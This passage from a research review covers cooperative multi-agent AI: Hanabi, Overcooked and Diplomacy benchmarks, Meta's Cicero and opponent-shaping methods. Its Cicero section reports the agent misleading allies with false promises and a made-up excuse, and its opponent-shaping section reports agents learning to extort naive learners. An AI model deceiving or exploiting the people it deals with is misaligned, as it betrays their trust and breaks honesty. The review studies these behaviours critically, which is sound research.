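The method thus assumes that a partner's past moves were random but that future moves will be sensible. Suppose a partner reveals that a card is green. The agent learns only that the card is green, because a random player does not choose hints according to which cards are playable. Agents that interpret hints this way cannot develop a code. They still have reason to give a partner useful facts, because they expect the partner to use them sensibly. In the pet game, Alice can tell that the lamp would mean nothing to Bob, so she removes the barrier and the pair earns 5 points. Under an older approach, the cognitive hierarchy, the first-level Alice expects Bob to move at random in the future as well, so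 she sees no point in informing him and ends the game for 1 point.

Hu and colleagues proved that, in games where players take turns, this calculation has exactly one solution for a given π₀ and T, so agents trained separately should arrive at the same policy. They then repeated the procedure with π₁ in place of π₀. The resulting level-2 agent interprets past moves as those of a level-1 player, who shares useful facts and plays good cards, and each higher level likewise assumes a player one level below. Hanabi has far too many possible histories to compute the sum exactly, so a separate network estimates the player's own hand by assuming that past moves came from π₀, and the agent learns from simulated continuations.

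The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The bot in the last column learned to imitate people from games on an online platform.

| Training method | With its own copy | With agents from other runs | With the human-imitating bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD, a self-play method | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Variant of the cognitive hierarchy | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
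| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Other-Play (2020) stops agents from basing codes on interchangeable features such as card colours, but the designer has to list these features in advance. Its agents consistently settled on hinting numbers, which made them compatible with each other but much less compatible with the bot that imitates human players. A high cross-play score therefore does not guarantee that an agent can play with people.

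The level-1 result fits poorly with the agenda's emphasis on recursive beliefs. The level-1 agent infers nothing about what its partner knows from the partner's choices, yet it plays far better with unfamiliar partners than self-play agents that infer a great deal. Recursion itself is not to blame, however, since the score with the human-imitating bot rises from 13.56 to 16.76 at the higher levels, where the agents reason more deeply.

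Deeper levels did not help with every partner. With a bot that communicates through numbers, the score peaked at 15.99 at level 2 and fell to 14.46 at level 4.

Self-play agents do badly with unfamiliar partners because their inferences rest only on each other. One player reads "blue" as "play" because the other means it that way, and the other means it that way because the first reads it so. Off-belief learning gives this chain of inferences a starting point that any agent can work out alone. The Cooperative AI agenda's caution about recursive reasoning concerned players who reason their way out of cooperation. Self-play agents in Hanabi have a different problem, since they reason correctly about their copies but wrongly about everybody else. This suggests that a shared starting point matters more than the depth of the reasoning.

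Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has a limit. An off-belief agent interprets every partner's moves using the same fixed assumption, whereas people adapt to each other and establish new conventions during a game.

### Fictitious co-play in Overcooked

In Overcooked, two cooks move around a small grid, put three ingredients into a pot, wait, and deliver the soup for a shared reward. Both see the whole kitchen, so they don't need hints, and their conventions concern movement and the division of labour. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, the cooks block each other unless they walk in the same direction. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced the game as a test and found that agents trained without human data did very well when paired with themselves but far worse with a model of a human player. To address this, it recorded people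 playing, trained a model to imitate them, and used that model as a training partner.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) replaced recordings of human play with a varied set of trained partners. Two of the five researchers, Kevin McKee and Edward Hughes, had also co-written the 2020 agenda. The team's method, called fictitious co-play, first trains 32 agents separately in self-play and keeps an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained snapshot of each. The separate runs produce partners with different conventions, and the snapshots add different levels of skill. The method then freezes these 96 partners and trains a new agent to play well with all of them. Because the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them.

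This agent has no explicit model of its partner. Its network has a memory, so it can respond to what the partner has done so far, and such implicit predictions count under the agenda's definition. The unskilled partners were essential. Without these earlier snapshots, deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game with a human-imitating partner, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. Enlarging the population from 32 to 128 made hardly any difference.

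In the human study, 114 people recruited online each played 20 one-minute games across five kitchens, with partners in shuffled order. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent (p < 0.001), including the agent trained with a human model. Participants also preferred it to every alternative, though only narrowly to the agent trained with a human model (p = 0.047). Strouse and colleagues recorded only 25 games between people and used half of the data to build that agent's training partner. The study therefore shows that training with a varied population can beat training with a small amount of human data, but it does not test a large amount.

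People differ in their preferences as well as in skill and convention. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, so all the training partners make it. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the fictitious co-play agent ruins it. The agent had never trained with a partner who had a preference that lowered the score. Later work deliberately searched for different conventions instead of relying on chance. In the user study of *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained this way scored higher than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

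### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents in Overcooked were mostly failing because they met situations they never saw in training. A stranger who moves a little differently, or leaves a plate on an unusual counter, puts the agent in such a situation, and it may then just stand in a corner. If so, these results are weaker evidence about how well agents understand their partners.

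To test this, Gessler and colleagues collected situations that arose when separately trained agents played together and used them as starting points for further self-play, so each agent still trained only with itself. In the largest kitchen, ordinary agents scored 163 with their copies and 59 with strangers, while agents given the additional starting points scored 184 and 140. In a kitchen that forces the cooks to pass items to each other, the gap between the two scores shrank from 61 points to 8. Two of the five kitchens had almost no gap from the start. In the ring-shaped kitchen, agents given the additional starting points still scored 71 points lower with strangers. But broader experience of the kitchen explains much of what had looked like a better understanding of partners.

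Their new version of the game makes communication necessary. In some tasks, for example, only one cook can see the recipe and must give up points to reveal it or find a way to signal it. In the simple form of that task, self-play agents scored 154 with copies and −55 with strangers, and fictitious co-play scored 64 and 46. Where partners had to agree on a signal during the game, no method averaged more than 23 with strangers. The researchers used a small population for fictitious co-play and did not test off-belief learning, which they expected to do well on the first task and poorly on the second.

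Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, obtained a similar result by varying the kitchens instead of the partners. Their agent trained only with itself, in kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. In 100 new kitchens, fictitious co-play agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero, and so did agents trained with E3T, a method that includes a network for predicting the partner's actions. The cross-environment agents could cope with both new kitchens and new partners. The Cooperative AI Foundation, the agenda's institutional successor, helped to fund this work and so has some claim to credit.

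Jha and colleagues also had 80 people play in two of the standard kitchens. The cross-environment agent outscored fictitious co-play (p < 0.001), even though fictitious co-play had trained in those kitchens and the cross-environment agent had not. E3T scored highest. It explicitly predicts its partner, but it had also trained in those kitchens and with a partner whose moves contained added randomness, so nobody can tell which of these helped. Participants liked the cross-environment agents better, and these agents bumped into people least often. The researchers suggest that an agent that gives way to people may lose points when the people play badly.

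### Both approaches with human-like Hanabi partners

The challenge by Dizdarević and colleagues lets researchers compare off-belief learning and fictitious co-play in Hanabi, the harder game. They trained stand-ins for human players on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online Hanabi community. The stand-ins first learned to imitate the recorded moves, then practised by playing with themselves, with a penalty for departing from human play. Entrants may train on only 3,079 published games and get a single run of 1,000 games with the stand-ins. The stand-ins stay on a server so that nobody can tune an agent to them.

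| Method, two players | Average score with the stand-ins | Error in predicting human moves (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Training with a model of human players | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Plain self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the community's conventions | 9.91 | not tested |
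| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | not tested |
| Pure imitation of the published games | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The stand-ins averaged 22.76 when playing with each other. Off-belief learning came closest to that score without any human data, and fictitious co-play did much worse than its Overcooked results would suggest. The last row is the most instructive for the prediction test, because it shows that predicting a partner's usual behaviour is of little use to an agent that cannot act well on the predictions. Pure imitation predicted human moves best but was by far the worst partner, because an imitator makes mistakes in unfamiliar positions and three mistakes reduce the score to zero.

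DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason step by step, received the game state as text and had no special training for Hanabi. Its median score with two players was zero. With three players, it averaged 14.62, the highest score in a comparison that did not include off-belief learning. Dizdarević and colleagues could run only 100 games per setting. These results are for one model from early 2025, so they don't show how well language models play at the end of 2026.

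The stand-ins are also an imperfect substitute for people. Their most likely move matched the human one 63% of the time in two-player games and 43–44% of the time in three-player games, and the researchers had not yet tested them in games with people. All the recorded players followed one community's written conventions. A high score therefore indicates that an agent suits experienced players from that community, who may have little in common with a beginner.

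### Matching depths of reasoning

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used the language model LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct to build agents that try to work out how deeply their partners reason. An order-0 agent does not model its partner's reasoning. An order-1 agent assumes its partner is order 0, predicts the partner's move and chooses the best response. An order-2 agent assumes its partner is order 1. Two agents match when their orders differ by one, because the higher-order agent's assumption about its partner is then correct.

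In the simplest task, two agents each choose A or B for 15 rounds and earn 5 points whenever their choices differ. Suppose both have just chosen A. An agent of order 0 switches to B. If its partner is of order 1, the partner expects the switch and stays with A, so they succeed. If both agents are of order 1, each expects the other to switch, so both stay with A and fail again.

| Task | Matched pairs | Mismatched pairs |
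|---|---|---|
| Choosing differently, remembering one round (points, maximum 75) | 75 | 0 |
| Passing each other on a grid (steps, limit 30) | 5.9–6.1 | 23.4–30 |
| The same on a narrower grid (steps, limit 30) | 7.1–8.1 | 29.9–30 |
| Delivering soup in Overcooked (steps, limit 100) | 43.8–51.0 | 83.5–100 |

The adaptive agent simulates three partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and tracks how often each correctly predicts the real partner's move. It uses these records to choose which prediction to respond to. With partners of a fixed order, it earned between 70 and 75 points in the choosing task. When two adaptive agents were paired, the version that always uses the prediction from the simulated partner with the best record so far scored 0, because both agents kept adjusting in the same way. A version that picks among the predictions with some randomness scored 68.

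The size of these effects is due in large part to the experimental design. Mu and colleagues prescribed each agent's depth of reasoning, made the kitchen symmetrical to increase the difficulty, and started the choosing task from a failure. In a two-option game, agents that follow the same rule from the same position are bound to collide. With three options and more random output from the language model, mismatched pairs earned between 40.5 and 66 points and matched pairs between 46.5 and 74, so the ranges overlapped. In Overcooked games with a mixture of partners, the best adaptive agent needed 48.05 steps on average, compared with 49.09 for an ordinary agent trained with a population. The results show that a mismatch in reasoning depth can ruin coordination when a task has few good solutions and the players are predictable, but not how often real partners differ in this way.

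### Scores on the five tests

| Test | Off-belief learning in Hanabi | Fictitious co-play and cross-environment training in Overcooked | Adaptive theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Not shown: an imitator predicted human moves better | Not tested: the agents make no explicit forecasts | Partial: it identifies the order of partners built to have one |
| New partners | Pass: 23.76 in cross-play and 21.04 with human stand-ins | Pass with people, but fictitious co-play fails in new kitchens | Partial: only a slight lead with other kinds of agent |
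| Use | Partial: it responds to a partner's moves but interprets all partners alike | Partial: people found the agents adaptive, but no experiment isolated the cause | Pass: the estimated order determines the response |
| Joint gain | Pass for common interests only | Pass for common interests only | Pass for common interests only |
| Soundness | Partial: nobody has checked the newest stand-ins against people | Weak for the original kitchens, where unfamiliar situations explain much of the failure | Partial: symmetrical tasks enlarge the effect |

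The criterion of joint gain is easy to meet in these games because all players receive the same reward. An agent that improves its own result also improves its partner's, and no player has a reason to mislead another. A level-2 off-belief agent can therefore safely assume that hints come from a player who shares useful facts. In a negotiation, the other side could exploit that assumption. Hu and colleagues left extending the method to games with conflicting interests for future work.

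## Cicero: predicting other players in Diplomacy

Players in Diplomacy do not share a reward as they do in Hanabi and Overcooked, so cooperation is risky. Seven players each command a European power before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then submit their orders simultaneously. Equal forces block each other, so a player who wants to advance usually needs another player's army or fleet to "support" the move. Agreements are not binding, so an ally, who is also a competitor, may be lying.

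*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, an agent from Meta that plays the full game with people in English. In versions without dialogue, an earlier self-play agent had been superhuman with two players but did badly with several people, because it too had private conventions that did not fit what human allies expected. The *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) note that Cooperative AI researchers, including Dafoe, had proposed Diplomacy for studying cooperation between parties whose interests only partly agree.

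### From a conversation to a move

Cicero combines a language model, which writes the messages, with a planning module, which chooses the moves. Its training data came from games on the website webDiplomacy, including 40,408 games with dialogue that contained almost 13 million messages. Cicero recomputes its plan whenever it sends or receives a message.

Cicero starts with a model that imitates human players. It uses the board, the recent moves and the conversation to estimate what each player will do. On its own, this model is easy to fool. In one example, it gave a 94% probability to England shipping an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to ship the army to Belgium. There was no such agreement, but the model now gave Belgium an 85% probability, because people rarely write such a message unless there is an agreement.

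A planning algorithm called piKL corrects for this by considering what each player stands to gain. It assumes that player *i* looks for the policy πᵢ that maximises

Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the other players, uᵢ for player *i*'s expected final score, and τᵢ for the imitation model's forecast for that player. D_KL measures how far πᵢ departs from τᵢ, and λ sets the penalty for departing. For fixed expectations about the others, the best policy gives each action *a* a probability proportional to τᵢ(*a*) × exp(Q(*a*)/λ), where Q(*a*) is the expected score from that action.

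Suppose the imitation model assigns a 90% probability to a neighbour holding its position and 10% to it attacking, and attacking would raise the neighbour's expected score by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.3, the predicted chance of an attack rises only to 12%. With λ = 0.03 it is 37%, and with λ = 0.001 the attack is practically certain. Because the right λ is unknown, Cicero samples from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, rescaled to suit the situation. The range covers both players who do what the conversation suggests and players who choose whatever gives them the highest expected score.

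Cicero makes a separate forecast for each opponent, using only the conversation it has had with that opponent. If Cicero plays Italy and has talked privately with Austria about a move to Venice, its forecast for France must not depend on that conversation. Each calculation covers both players, so it also includes what the opponent can expect from Cicero. Meta describes this as predicting the moves that other players think Cicero will make, which is a shallow case of recursive beliefs. Cicero then combines the forecasts and adjusts them for deals that other players have probably made without its knowledge.

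Cicero picks the action with the highest expected score against this combined forecast, with only a small penalty (λ = 0.003) for departing from what a human would do after the same conversation. It then builds an "intent" for each message from its own planned move and a move for the recipient. The recipient's move is the one that is best for Cicero among those the recipient might plausibly make. The language model writes a message to fit the intent, and filters remove nonsense and messages that contradict it. In sensitive situations, Cicero also predicts how the recipient would react to each of eight candidate messages and discards the three that would harm its own prospects most.

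Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the result with a game in which Cicero, as France, offered England a truce. When England accepted, Cicero predicted an English retreat with 85% probability and pulled back. When England refused, Cicero predicted an English attack with about 90% probability and attacked first. In a third reply, England accepted on condition that France also vacate Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdrew its fleet but left its armies in place, because moving them would have made it too vulnerable.

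### What Cicero does not model

Cicero plans only for the current turn, and the moves for later turns in an intent come from imitating people. It works out whether the sender of a message would gain by acting differently, but doesn't estimate whether the message is a lie. It uses the same range of λ for every player, so it has no explicit estimate of how trustworthy each one is, although the conversation and recent moves can shift the forecast.

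Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. This is a serious omission because Diplomacy depends on trust. The network that estimates the value of a position takes the board and recent moves as input, but not the dialogue. Breaking a promise therefore lowers the estimate only as far as the damage shows on the board, and an ally's resentment is not counted directly.

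### The league and the simulations

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation rounds. Nobody told its 82 opponents that they were playing with an AI. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the score, against 12.4% for the humans, and finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It came second among the 19 who played at least five games.

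The usual summary, "more than double the human average", slightly overstates Cicero's performance. The seven scores in each game add up to 100%, so an even share is 14.3%. Cicero's score of 25.8% is 1.8 times an even share, but it also lowers the average for the other six players to (100 − 25.8)/6 = 12.4%.

Brown and colleagues also ran simulations to see which components mattered. One agent of the type in the left-hand column played six copies of another agent, so an even share was again 14.3%.

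| Single agent | Score against six imitation agents (%) | Score against six copies of Cicero (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0 | 14.3 |
| Cicero, sending no messages | 13.7 | not tested |
| Cicero, sending none and ignoring those it receives | 10.8 | 10.5 |
| Cicero, without intents or filters | 35.5 | 14.5 |
| Cicero, with position values learned only from human games | 25.8 | 8.2 |
| Imitation agent, without planning | 14.3 | 4.5 |

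None of these versions removes only the prediction of other players. The closest comparison is between the two silent versions, where using the other players' messages to predict their moves raised the score by 2.9 points, though each score has a margin of error of more than one point. The larger drop, from 32.0 to 13.7, is less informative than it looks because the imitation agents became friendlier when they received more messages, almost regardless of content. A version of Cicero that sent more messages scored 50.4% against them.

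The league games offer better evidence. Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero had planned before each round of talks with those it gave afterwards. The talks raised the number of support orders that matched the other player's actual move from 2.1 to 2.6 per game, so Cicero did use what it learned in conversation. It still coordinated less than the human players, who managed 3.5.

### Strong tactics, weaker negotiation

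Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested whether Cicero's results came from its diplomacy. They ran 24 games with two to four people each, filled the other seats with copies of Cicero, and told the players that bots were present. Cicero won 20 of the games. With 99 of the 168 seats, it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. Its advantage was clearer in supply centres, of which it averaged 7.9 as Austria and 6.9 as Turkey, while people playing those powers averaged about one. As Italy, which needs careful coordination of armies and fleets, it did only slightly better than people (4.1 against 3.9).

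The researchers also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven players could send messages. Depending on the game, they sent normal messages, only the parts about moves, or random messages from old games. The differences in results between these conditions were too small to distinguish from chance. The best condition added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, whereas playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Meta's simulations suggest that dialogue may have a somewhat larger effect, since a Cicero that neither wrote nor read messages scored 10.5% against six normal copies, below an equal share of about 14.3%.

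To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked the human players for their intended moves before each round of talks and took Cicero's from its logs. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move they had not already planned. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts with other people, and Cicero in 10.9% of its attempts with people. People persuaded Cicero in only 8.6% of attempts, which made it hard to manipulate but also hard to win over to a joint plan.

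Some of this gap may come from distrust. Players became good at recognising Cicero, and they marked about 5% of their own messages to it as lies, compared with 2% of those to each other. They may have ignored reasonable proposals because a bot made them. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of poor messages from Cicero, and the league, where nobody knew a bot was playing, did not measure persuasion in this way.

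### Did Cicero deceive its allies?

Meta's team called Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's creators, as saying that all its messages correspond to moves it plans at the time, but that its plans sometimes change. Posting on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, the team gave a practical reason for this design, saying that the best players seldom lie because lying destroys the trust they have built. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* likewise reported that honesty is more common at a high level of play, where long-term alliances allow more complex strategies.

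*AI Deception* (2023) disputes this account and calls Cicero "an expert liar". Its main example comes from Meta's transcripts. As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England against any invasion there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. The plan to attack came before the promise, so a change of mind does not explain it. In another game, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and said it had expected Russia to attack first. After a ten-minute technical failure, it also explained its absence by claiming to have been on the phone with a girlfriend.

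The two sides use different definitions. *AI Deception* defines deception as any systematic creation of false beliefs for a purpose other than truth, whether or not the system has intentions, while Meta's claim concerns whether a message matches the current plan. In a test with an early version, only 20 of 1,013 messages contradicted the plan, and the filter caught 65% of such messages. The design did not protect promises about later turns, because Cicero filled in those turns by imitating people, who sometimes lie. This may be how the promise to England got through, though nobody has traced it. If the plan changed during a turn, Cicero had no way to ensure that it warned an ally it had just reassured, because the component that decided when to write had no access to the plan.

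The transcripts prove that Cicero misled allies, but selected examples cannot show how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the cases their detector flagged were real, and it missed false promises of alliance that named no specific move. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the label "expert liar", or with the view of Wongkamjan's co-author Jonathan May, quoted in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), that Cicero's messages do not reflect what it is doing. Players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of each other's.

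An honest statement of a plan is worth little to an ally if the plan may change a minute later. This is a problem of commitment more than of understanding. DeepMind's *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* instead let Diplomacy agents negotiate explicit agreements about their moves. It found that agents that punish those who break agreements help to sustain honesty.

### Language-model agents since Cicero

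Cicero needed a large collection of human games and several purpose-built components. Newer agents rely more on general language models. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software for testing any such model in the full game and compares how often different models break their promises. It also describes two agents from 2024: Richelieu, which improves through self-play, and DipLLM, which needs little additional training.

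This work has made Diplomacy a more convenient test, but so far it offers little evidence on whether the agents predict their allies well or keep them for long. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) observes that many studies of language models in the game focus on the final result and leave the negotiations relatively unexplored. It also cites work in which changing the prompt made a cooperative negotiator adversarial. An agent that keeps its promises may therefore be following its instructions as much as acting on an understanding of what its ally wants.

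### Cicero's success and its partners' gains

The total score in Diplomacy is fixed, so Cicero's extra 11.5 points in the average league game had to come from other players. Joint gain can therefore be tested only by whether the players who worked with Cicero did better than they would have with a human ally. Neither Bakhtin and colleagues nor Wongkamjan and colleagues report that comparison. In the 2024 survey, 52% of the responses disagreed that the player had been able to make plans with the AIs, while 31% disagreed with the same statement about other players. Cicero could use its forecasts to support an alliance or, as the agenda's warning about coercion would suggest, to find a neighbour's weak border, and its score does not distinguish between these uses.

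| Test | Cicero |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Partial: piKL had predicted strong human players better than imitation in earlier work, but the team published no accuracy figures for the league |
| New partners | Pass: 82 human opponents, though from the website that supplied the training games |
| Use | Pass: replies changed its plans, and talks improved its coordination |
| Joint gain | Not shown: Cicero gained, but nobody measured whether its allies did |
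| Soundness | Partial: independent games confirmed its tactical strength, but winning proved a poor measure of negotiation |

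## Opponent shaping: modelling how the other side learns

Cicero did not model how its conduct would affect its later relations with other players. Opponent shaping, which means choosing actions for their effect on how another agent will learn or adapt, addresses that omission. Researchers have studied it mainly in the iterated (repeated) Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Why independent learners end in defection

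In a common version of the game, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Some of the experiments below subtract 2 from every payoff, which doesn't change the best strategies, so their scores have been converted to the scale used here.

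A simple strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A "naive" learner treats the other player's strategy as fixed and adjusts its own five probabilities step by step in whatever direction raises its expected score.

Suppose the other player cooperates with probability *p* after the learner has cooperated and *q* after it has defected. By cooperating, the learner loses 1 point now and gains an average of 2(*p* − *q*) points in the next round. If a point in the next round is worth 0.96 of a point now, cooperation is worthwhile only if 1.92(*p* − *q*) > 1, so *p* must exceed *q* by about 0.52. When *p* and *q* are random numbers between 0 and 1, this happens in only about 11% of cases.

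Most early opponents therefore make defection the better choice. As both players learn to defect, *p* and *q* fall towards zero and the gap between them closes. Tit-for-tat, with *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, would make cooperation worthwhile for the other player. But a naive learner has no reason to move towards it, because it ignores how its strategy affects what the other player learns.

### LOLA's look-ahead

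Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, added that effect to the calculation. Their method, LOLA, predates the Cooperative AI agenda by three years. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two players' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected scores. A naive learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

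Δθ₂ is the next learning step of a naive opponent. The symbol ∇₂ stands for the direction in which a small change to θ₂ raises a score fastest, and η is the size of the step. For small steps, the LOLA agent changes its own strategy by

Δθ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The term δ∇₁V₁ is the ordinary step of a naive learner. In the other term, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the agent's strategy would change the opponent's next step, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent would gain from a change in the opponent's strategy. If the agent becomes quicker to reward cooperation and punish defection, the opponent's next step will be towards cooperation, which benefits the agent. LOLA therefore pushes strategies towards tit-for-tat.

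In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of naive learners averaged 0.02 points per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned 0.72 and the naive learner earned 0.46, both more than under mutual defection.

LOLA assumes that the opponent learns by taking a naive step of a known size. Its standard version also needs the opponent's exact parameters, which a real opponent would rarely reveal. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version with opponent modelling, which estimates the parameters from observed moves. They used the Coin Game, where taking a coin of the other player's colour earns 1 point and costs the other player 2. LOLA agents that knew each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. Agents that estimated the parameters did so about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected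 from players who ignore colour.

The method is also inconsistent when both sides use it, because each agent wrongly treats the other as a naive learner. This can lead to heavy losses in the Chicken Game, where two drivers head towards each other and each loses 100 points if neither swerves. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports that pairs of LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because each kept going straight to make the other swerve.

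### Repairs, and the discovery of extortion

*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) tried to remove the inconsistency. A LOLA agent could instead assume that its opponent also uses LOLA, or that the opponent assumes the same of it, and so on, but this series does not always converge. COLA trains two neural networks to produce learning steps *f*₁ and *f*₂ that are consistent with each other, so that *f*₁ = α∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + *f*₂) and likewise for *f*₂, where α is the step size.

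Earlier researchers had suspected that inconsistency caused LOLA to move away from stable solutions. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent steps can also move away from them. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, COLA reached a nearly optimal total score but did not find tit-for-tat, and it still needed full access to the opponent's parameters and payoffs.

Lu and colleagues stopped assuming a particular learning rule for the opponent. Their agent, M-FOS, plays a "meta-game" in which each move is the choice of a strategy for a whole episode. The opponent learns from each episode in its own way, and M-FOS learns by trial and error which sequence of strategies leads the opponent to behave in ways that increase M-FOS's reward. In simple games M-FOS still observes the opponent's current strategy, but in the Coin Game it observes only how the opponent plays.

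This freedom led M-FOS to extortion, a kind of strategy William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner might cooperate with probability 5/7 after the other side has cooperated and never after it has defected. If the other side cooperates in a share *c* of all rounds, the extortioner cooperates in 5*c*/7 of them. The extortioner averages 2*c* − 5*c*/7 = 9*c*/7 points and the victim 10*c*/7 − *c* = 3*c*/7. The extortioner always gets three times as much, but the victim still does best by cooperating every time, because that earns it 3/7 of a point per round and always defecting earns it nothing.

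Lu and colleagues measured the average scores per round while the agents were learning:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA and naive learner | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperated reliably, then alternated between extortion and plain defection. The learner adjusted too slowly and scored less than the 0 points it could have secured by always defecting. Lu and colleagues trained one version of M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best of many candidates, and that version exploited LOLA. The version they trained with standard reinforcement learning cooperated with LOLA, with scores of 0.97 and 0.98.

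Pairs of M-FOS agents cooperated when their training began with naive learners as partners and gradually replaced them with copies of M-FOS. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) introduced a related agent called Shaper and again found extortion-like strategies, in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues showed in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that LOLA and some of its successors share a simple mechanism. The "advantage" of an action is how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation. Their method takes the agent's advantage and adds a term that multiplies the agent's past advantages by the other player's current one. The agent becomes more likely to choose actions that benefit the other player if the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, and less likely to if it has gone badly. In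 effect, the agent reciprocates without simulating the opponent's learning step. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), the method also works with more than two agents and when agents see only part of their environment.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) corrected how shaping agents assign credit to their actions. Learners usually update their strategy from a batch of games played in parallel, so a single action has only a small effect on the learner's next update, but that update changes the learner's behaviour in every later game. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game. The new rule, COALA-PG, counts later results across the whole batch, and it doesn't need the opponent's parameters or learning rule. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same kind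 of network with the M-FOS rule, the whole group ended up defecting.

They also worked out why selfish shaping can end in cooperation. An agent that can shape a naive learner will extort it, but when two such agents try to extort each other, they fail and push each other towards cooperation. If both players use the strategy in the 5/7 example, cooperation soon breaks down and neither earns anything, so each would gain by cooperating more often after the other has cooperated. If both raise that probability from 5/7 to 1, they are playing tit-for-tat. However, naive learners have to stay in the group. Groups made up only of shaping agents remained stuck in defection because none of them could observe how a learner responds to being rewarded or punished.

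LOLA had combined both kinds of experience by accident. It simulates a naive learner that starts from the other LOLA agent's strategy. If it simulates only a few learning steps, this learner still resembles another extortioner, and the two LOLA agents cooperate. After many steps the learner no longer resembles one, and the agents try to extort each other and earn little.

### Inferring the co-player within a single game

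Meulemans and colleagues still needed two kinds of agent, one that learned quickly and one that observed that learning on a slower timescale. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, removed this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026). They trained agents that take both roles at once.

Their agents are small recurrent networks that take the whole history of the game so far as input before each move. Each game lasts 100 rounds. An agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy of the five-number type, with each number drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent isn't told which kind of co-player it faces, so it has to infer this from the moves.

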